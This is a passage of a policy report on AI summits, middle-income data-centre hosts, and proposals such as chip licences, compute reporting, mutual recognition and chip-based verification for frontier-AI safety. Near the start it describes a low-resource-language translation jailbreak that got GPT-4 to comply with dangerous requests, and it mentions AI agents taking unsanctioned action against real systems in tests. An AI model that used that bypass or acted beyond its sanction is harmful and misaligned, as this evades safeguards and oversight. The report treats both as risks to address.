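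The second part of the New Delhi commitment could help safety more than its description suggests. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated dangerous requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and GPT-4 complied 79% of the time. An attacker with a translation tool can therefore get around a safeguard that works only in English. If companies use the commitment to test whether models refuse dangerous requests in Hindi, Tamil or Zulu, and not just how well they answer in those languages, India will have improved a safety practice that the earlier summits neglected.

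*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the summit as a decisive shift in focus from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. That account of the shift is accurate, but "theoretical" is a loaded word, especially since AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems in tests a few months later.

India also secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments during the summit, according to its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw (NewsX, 2026). It joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains that aims to counter China's AI efforts, while China endorsed the summit's declaration. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls countries such as India "technological swing states". These states have enough technical capacity to matter to both great powers, and they gain influence by delaying commitments, aligning selectively and mediating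 between rival sets of rules. A host following that strategy has good reason to prefer a text that everyone can sign, and one that both Washington and Beijing will sign is unlikely to contain firm limits on frontier models.

### The UN, BRICS and the evaluation network

None of the five countries was a founding member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the body that does the most technical work on safety testing. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US formed it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Kenya is a lower-middle-income country, like India, so income alone does not explain who takes part. India announced its own safety institute two months after the network formed.

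Schwab and colleagues score countries from 0 to 10 on their participation in international AI governance. A third of the score comes from membership of the OECD's AI partnership, a third from support for the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI, and a third from engagement at the four AI summits. India scores 8.69, Brazil 5.52 and the UAE 1.07. The partnership and the Hiroshima process are worth 3.3 points each, so the UAE cannot have received credit for either. Its score seems low for a government that signed at both Bletchley and Seoul. The measure also covers only how often a country takes part, not what it argues for.

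Brazil, India and the UAE are members of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, and Malaysia and Vietnam are partner countries. BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and stressed sovereignty, development and access to technology, but set no limits on dangerous capabilities. China and Russia are also members, so the statement is weak evidence of what the hosting countries would ask for on their own.

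Their record at the UN is more favourable to safety. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. In February 2026 it approved the panel's membership by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, so none of the five hosting countries did. The panel can assess evidence on AI's risks but cannot regulate anyone.

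India has opposed a new international process on at least one AI question. In December 2023 it was one of four countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while Brazil supported it. India wanted to keep the subject in the existing arms-control talks in Geneva. Its reasons were military, so the vote is weak evidence of whether data-centre investment affects its diplomacy.

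Malaysia and Vietnam mostly act through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix*, a 2025 commentary, points out that ASEAN's guide on AI governance is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. It adds that ASEAN had not participated meaningfully as a bloc in the OECD partnership or the Paris summit. It warns that the region could end up receiving norms set elsewhere, and that uneven oversight of data centres invites regulatory arbitrage. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, tried to fill part of the gap by proposing a regional AI safety network. Vietnam's binding AI law came after the commentary.

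### Dilution or wider participation?

International declarations have become vaguer about severe risks, but there is no public record of India or any of the other four hosting countries asking for weaker wording.

The summits turned away from severe risks in Paris, a year before New Delhi, which also suggests that middle-income countries were not the main cause. India co-chaired the Paris summit, so it shares some responsibility, but France was the host and set the theme. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain then refused to sign even the mild final statement. In New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government rejected global governance of AI altogether.

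Rich countries have also dropped the word "safety" from their institutions. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American and Canadian institutes and the international network have also changed their names. A new name does not necessarily mean less safety work, and the British institute still tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. But governments that avoid the word in their own institutions are in a weak position to blame India for leaving it out of a declaration.

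This does not fully clear the hosting countries. A host strongly influences a summit's agenda, and India used that influence to promote access, skills and investment. It had a commercial reason to avoid alarming investors, even if it never asked anyone to remove any text. The most reasonable reading is that India's and America's priorities aligned, and that American opposition would have kept firm limits out of the text whoever hosted.

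The opposing argument concerns who had a say in the earlier norms. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that rich countries and their companies write AI rules and then expect everyone else to follow them. They use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. Britain, South Korea and France led the first three summits. As of July 2025, no Global Majority country had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international treaty on AI. Five Latin American countries helped negotiate it, but none of the five hosting countries did.

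Okolo and Raji especially object to inviting countries to sign agreements that others have already drafted. They recommend rotating leadership of international forums, regional centres of expertise in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, funding for delegates to attend meetings, and a larger role in writing technical standards. They see India's summit as a positive sign. The UAE does not fit their account well because it is rich and has a state-backed AI company that negotiates directly with Washington.

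Wider participation changes what people discuss. The African Union's AI strategy, which Okolo and Raji present as an example of countries setting their own priorities, groups risks into environmental harm, failures of AI systems such as bias, wider social harms such as unemployment, and threats to African values. Neither loss of control nor AI help with biological weapons has its own heading. The New Delhi declaration follows a similar pattern. Someone mainly concerned about frontier risk could reasonably conclude that broader forums will spend less time on it.

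A strong counterargument is that rules that exclude these countries do not bind them. If a dozen rich governments agreed on norms for frontier AI, those norms would have no force over a future developer in Hyderabad that sold only to Indians, and India would have little reason to enforce rules it had not helped write. India did agree at the 2024 Seoul summit to work on thresholds for severe risks, when others led the way. The New Delhi summit lost ground because nobody, including the governments that had pressed for those thresholds in 2024, made the larger group discuss them.

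Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. If the Geneva declaration is as vague about severe risks as the one from New Delhi, India's wish for data centres will look like a poor explanation for the New Delhi wording.

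## Which measures would keep safety commitments in force wherever the computing sits?

The most reliable measure is a legal duty on the developer that covers internal use and applies wherever its computers are. This duty does not depend on the host country's help. But it does not cover developers based outside the regulated markets, and it does little to protect model weights in a data centre that another company runs. The other proposals are meant to fill those two gaps, and most of them depend on the data centre's operator, the host government or the makers of American chips.

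### Which workloads belong in which countries?

Brookings suggests that governments ask which kinds of computing job can go to which countries and on what conditions, instead of whether frontier computing should go abroad at all. It plans to answer this question in a series of papers by about May 2027. It already treats inference for research, such as experiments on an unreleased model, as more sensitive than ordinary inference.

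A rough answer is already possible.

| Workload | Main danger at a bad site | Sensible location | Measures that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving older or open-weight models | Loss of service | Any hub | Ordinary cybersecurity |
| Serving the newest released models | Theft of weights | Hubs where the lab controls access to the machines | Hosting agreement, reports of theft |
| Training frontier models and using unreleased ones internally | Theft of a model whose safeguards are unfinished, or loss of control over it | The home country, or a site that the lab's own staff run and officials can inspect | Duties on the developer, inspection |
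| Renting computing to other developers | A dangerous model that no safety rule covers | Any hub that checks customers | Customer checks, reports of training runs |

Host governments could fairly object that the measure in the third row keeps the most valuable work in the United States, though a hub that accepted inspections could qualify for that work too.

### Duties that follow the developer

California's SB 53 already comes close to this measure. Legislators could improve on it in four ways:

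- Apply the duties expressly to the company and its affiliates wherever the computing happens.
- Cover a model from the start of training, even if only staff ever use it.
- Require a report of any theft of weights, whether or not it has hurt anyone.
- Make the safety framework name the sites that may hold unreleased weights and the companies that run them.

Congress could write these measures into the federal bills it is discussing. New York would have to drop its scope clause, and the EU would have to extend the AI Act's model duties to internal use, which would be a bigger change.

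These duties would address both the relocation of computing and the threat of it, because a lab could avoid them only by moving the company itself. The host country would pay nothing and could not veto them.

Labs would object that rivals in China or the Gulf would not bear the same burden. This objection is weak against requirements to document, test and report, which cost a large lab little, but stronger against a rule that delayed training.

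Officials would still learn about a foreign site mainly from the lab, which is a harder problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining national regulation with AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments would have to negotiate the two international measures, so national duties will have to come first.

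### Safety conditions in chip licences and hosting agreements

Chavez proposes three layers of control over American AI infrastructure abroad. First, the two governments agree on limits, such as how much computing a site may hold. American export officials then approve the operator under standard terms. Finally, the American company and the local operator write those terms into a contract that one of them can enforce.

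The second layer already exists as a BIS programme for pre-approved data centres, opened in October 2024. Approved operators accept audits and inspections and report how customers use the site. The host government must also assure the United States that the technology will be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). A year later, Chavez could find no approved operator in the Gulf. He suggested simplifying the programme and making it compulsory for large or risky sites.

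These terms don't address dangerous capabilities, but an added condition could require the operator to rent computing for training runs above 10^26 operations only to developers with a published safety framework. This would reach developers not otherwise covered, and the security terms in the same licence would reduce the exposure of model weights. The US government could probably add the condition deal by deal. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the government already attaches customer checks and reporting duties to particular approvals.

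Its bargaining position has weakened, however, because the main buyers in the UAE no longer need licences and the November rule did not add India to the countries whose buyers do. The next chance to bargain in the UAE may come in April 2027, when G42's exemption runs out.

Conditions could also push hosts towards Chinese suppliers. Chavez warns that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu build abroad without waiting for American decisions, and recommends starting with basic safeguards and adding more later. But G42's removal of Huawei equipment suggests that some hosts will accept demanding conditions to get American chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, which leaves other countries with few suppliers and may force them to accept conditions to keep their access.

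A host country that accepts terms because it has no alternative has a reason to look for one. Accepting safety terms is less demanding than breaking with China, and it would be easier if the host helped write them. Chavez suggests letting close allies help define security standards and share enforcement. India and Brazil would have more reason to cooperate if the offer included them.

### Customer checks and reports of large training runs

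Banks have to verify who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out computing. These companies would find out who owns each customer, estimate how much computing each job uses, and report any training run above a set computing threshold to a regulator.

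The US Commerce Department has proposed a similar rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. According to Lawfare, the cloud companies would report the expected computing power and the start and end dates of large training runs, including those arranged through resellers.

The operator does not need to read its customers' code. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that operators already have most of the information needed to tell training from inference and to work out how much computing a job has used. The second calculation is simple:

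operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of top speed × time

H100 chips running at a third of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic would need about 42 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. An operator with fewer than about 4,800 H100s could not perform that many operations within a year, so small operators would have nothing to report.

Requiring data-centre operators to report their customers to the host government is the best measure against developers not covered by safety commitments, because it reaches them through the company that owns the machines. It would also reveal a lab that had moved its training abroad. The host country would have to pass a law and staff an office. Malaysia's proposed monitoring law would come close to this if it also made operators name their customers. Under the November rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security already expects data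 centres to check whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, so operators will be collecting some of the information anyway.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* would have put more pressure on cloud companies. It warned them that they could be held partly responsible if they helped certain foreign customers train a controlled model and its weights then crossed a border without a licence.

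Customers will object that the reports reveal commercial secrets. Competitors would like to know, for example, that a lab has begun a training run three times as large as its last. The risk is greatest where the state has its own AI company, as in Abu Dhabi. Regulators could ask only for a broad range for the size of a run, but they would still learn something valuable. A developer could also avoid the reports by splitting its work among operators, so regulators in different countries would have to compare what they receive. It could also avoid them by owning its data centre, so the duty to report should cover owners that use their own chips.

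### Mutual recognition and the governance passport

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts safety tests done in another. Tshilidzi Marwala proposes a version of this in *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 United Nations University article. Governments would agree on which AI risks are unacceptable and align their laws with technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). To sell in a market, developers would then have to show a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they trained, tested and monitored the model.

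The article argues that developers may move to more permissive countries when audits become too burdensome, but it gives no example of an AI company doing so. The proposal does not depend on that claim. A country with few regulators could use an ISO standard instead of writing its own, which makes this one of the cheapest measures for a host country.

National accreditation bodies, which vouch for testing laboratories and certifiers, already accept each other's approvals through two international networks. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that these networks could support mutual recognition for AI but have yet to be extended to it. *Position* (2026) proposes a machine-readable "risk manifest" that a developer could reuse in several countries, like a passport. It recommends that governments reward companies for using one, for instance when buying AI systems.

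Unreliable tests would weaken any agreement between countries to recognise each other's safety evaluations. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that developers rely on red-teaming reports (accounts of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and benchmark scores, for which no standard methods exist. Outsiders therefore find the results hard to verify or reproduce. Countries also have little to recognise yet, because hardly any government legally requires developers to evaluate their models. If every country had to accept every other country's evaluations, a lab could choose the most lenient examiner.

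Governments could start with one type of evaluation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that AI safety institutes could agree on best practice for that evaluation and then put it into their national rules. Labs have a reason to help because they don't want to give each institute a different kind of access and repeat the same tests. Each country should also keep the right to retest a model, just as ports inspect foreign ships whatever certificates they carry.

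A passport would help with uncovered developers that want to sell abroad. It could also counter the dilution of norms if hosts helped set the standards. It would not address internal use, because a model needs a passport only when it enters a market.

### Verification built into chips

Chips could provide evidence that does not depend on the operator's honesty. Location checks are the closest to being ready for use. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is at most about 300 kilometres away. A server in Singapore would wait at least 25 milliseconds for a reply from a chip moved to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports a demonstration on Nvidia's H100s.

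The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could do the tracking.

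Location checks would help to catch smuggling, but they would not have caught Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips were where they were supposed to be. For safety commitments, a chip has to show what it is doing. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes three starting rules:

- Chips would produce a signed record of any training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only on approved machines, so that nobody could quietly copy them elsewhere.
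- Chips would check in regularly with an oversight authority, and those that failed to do so would lose some of their capabilities.

These rules would address uncovered developers, relocation and exposure. Compliance with the first could be checked quite discreetly, since a chip could confirm that a run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about the model. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants regional bodies under organisations such as ASEAN or Mercosur to do the checking, so that rich countries do not control it alone.

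The technology is not ready. Older chips would keep working for years without these features, and Gomes notes that most protected computing still runs on ordinary processors, which are too slow for large models. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that even location checks could give attackers a new way in.

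Hosts would also worry that a foreign government could disable their data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a supporter's defence of the bill, stresses that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch. Gomes's third rule would therefore need a separate law, and hosts would have good reason to resist it unless they shared control.

### Help for host countries' regulators

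Among host countries, Vietnam has inspectors but no safety standard for them to apply, and India has a safety institute without legal powers. An established body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could exchange staff with them, run joint tests and share its methods. The host government would then have to give its institute legal powers.

Institutes could also specialise, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests. India's could lead on testing whether safeguards hold in Indian languages. Smaller countries could pool their experts in shared bodies, which Gomes compares to the regional registries that distribute internet addresses.

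Giving host governments their own experts is the measure most likely to slow the dilution of safety norms, because it would let them argue for precise wording in international talks. The experts could also help protect model weights. The cost to hosts is modest, and foreign funds could cover part of it.

Funding alone will not quickly give a host country a capable regulator, because AI companies can outbid governments for people who know how to test frontier models, and officials may go easy on an industry that brings in so much investment. Host governments would do better to begin with the security of buildings, networks and staff, which their cybersecurity agencies already understand, and leave most testing of American models to institutes in the United States and Britain for now.

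### A hosting agreement for a 200-megawatt site

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a 200-megawatt site in Johor and the chips inside it, equivalent to 253,000 H100s. It rents three-quarters of the capacity to an American lab and the rest to other customers. Because the owner is not American, it needs a US licence for the chips, and BIS could make the agreement a condition of that licence. Malaysia's government would sign too.

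| Clause | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Workloads | The lab runs only released models. Training above 10^25 operations needs both governments' consent. | The operator logs each customer's chip-hours and type of job, and an auditor compares the totals with the electricity meter. |
| Customers | The operator identifies every customer's ultimate owner and reports any customer that uses more than 4 million H100-hours in three months. | The auditor traces a random sample of invoices back to whoever paid them. |
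| Weights | The lab keeps the decryption keys outside Malaysia, sees access logs live and can wipe its machines remotely. | The lab holds unannounced drills and times the deletion, and hired testers try to break in. |
| Incidents | The operator tells the lab at once about any unauthorised access, and both governments within 24 hours, even if nobody is hurt. | The auditor compares door and network logs with the reports. Staff may go straight to either regulator without losing their jobs. |
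| Inspection | Officials from both countries may enter together at a few hours' notice. | Inspectors draw the dates at random and match serial numbers with import records. |

The first clause is the hardest to check. The whole site could perform 10^25 operations in about 17 hours, and answering users' questions could take as many chip-hours as training, so total use is weak evidence of training. The operator would have to look at the pattern of use, because training usually keeps thousands of linked chips busy for days, while the load from answering questions rises and falls with demand. A lab determined to hide a training run might disguise the pattern, so its duties at home still matter.

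The customer threshold is roughly the amount of computing used in a training run of 10^25 operations, or about 1,800 H100s kept busy for three months. Some customers would reach it through inference alone, so a report would be a reason to ask questions but not evidence of wrongdoing by itself.

Keeping the encryption keys abroad gives less protection while the model is running, because the weights are then normally unencrypted in the chips' memory. The lab would still depend on the operator's guards and cameras, which the drills would test.

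Inspectors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. By the same formula as for thefts from dispersed sites, checking 150 machines would give a 95% chance of noticing if 2% were missing. This works only if the operator cannot guess the date or which machines will be checked. The blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the bill on this point. The bill lists "periodic" audits as one of the permitted mechanisms, and periodic visits could give a cheating operator time to prepare.

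Joint inspections and shared incident reports would partly answer the sovereignty objection, because Malaysian officials would see everything that American officials saw. Neither government would see the lab's code or its users' prompts, and the lab could keep the rest of the contract private. Malaysia would have to train inspectors, and the operator would pay for the auditor.

The agreement would be unfair if BIS imposed it only through licences, because an American cloud company with a site nearby would be exempt from the licence and so from all five clauses. BIS already requires exporters to file reports to use that exemption, so it could require them to accept the same clauses too.
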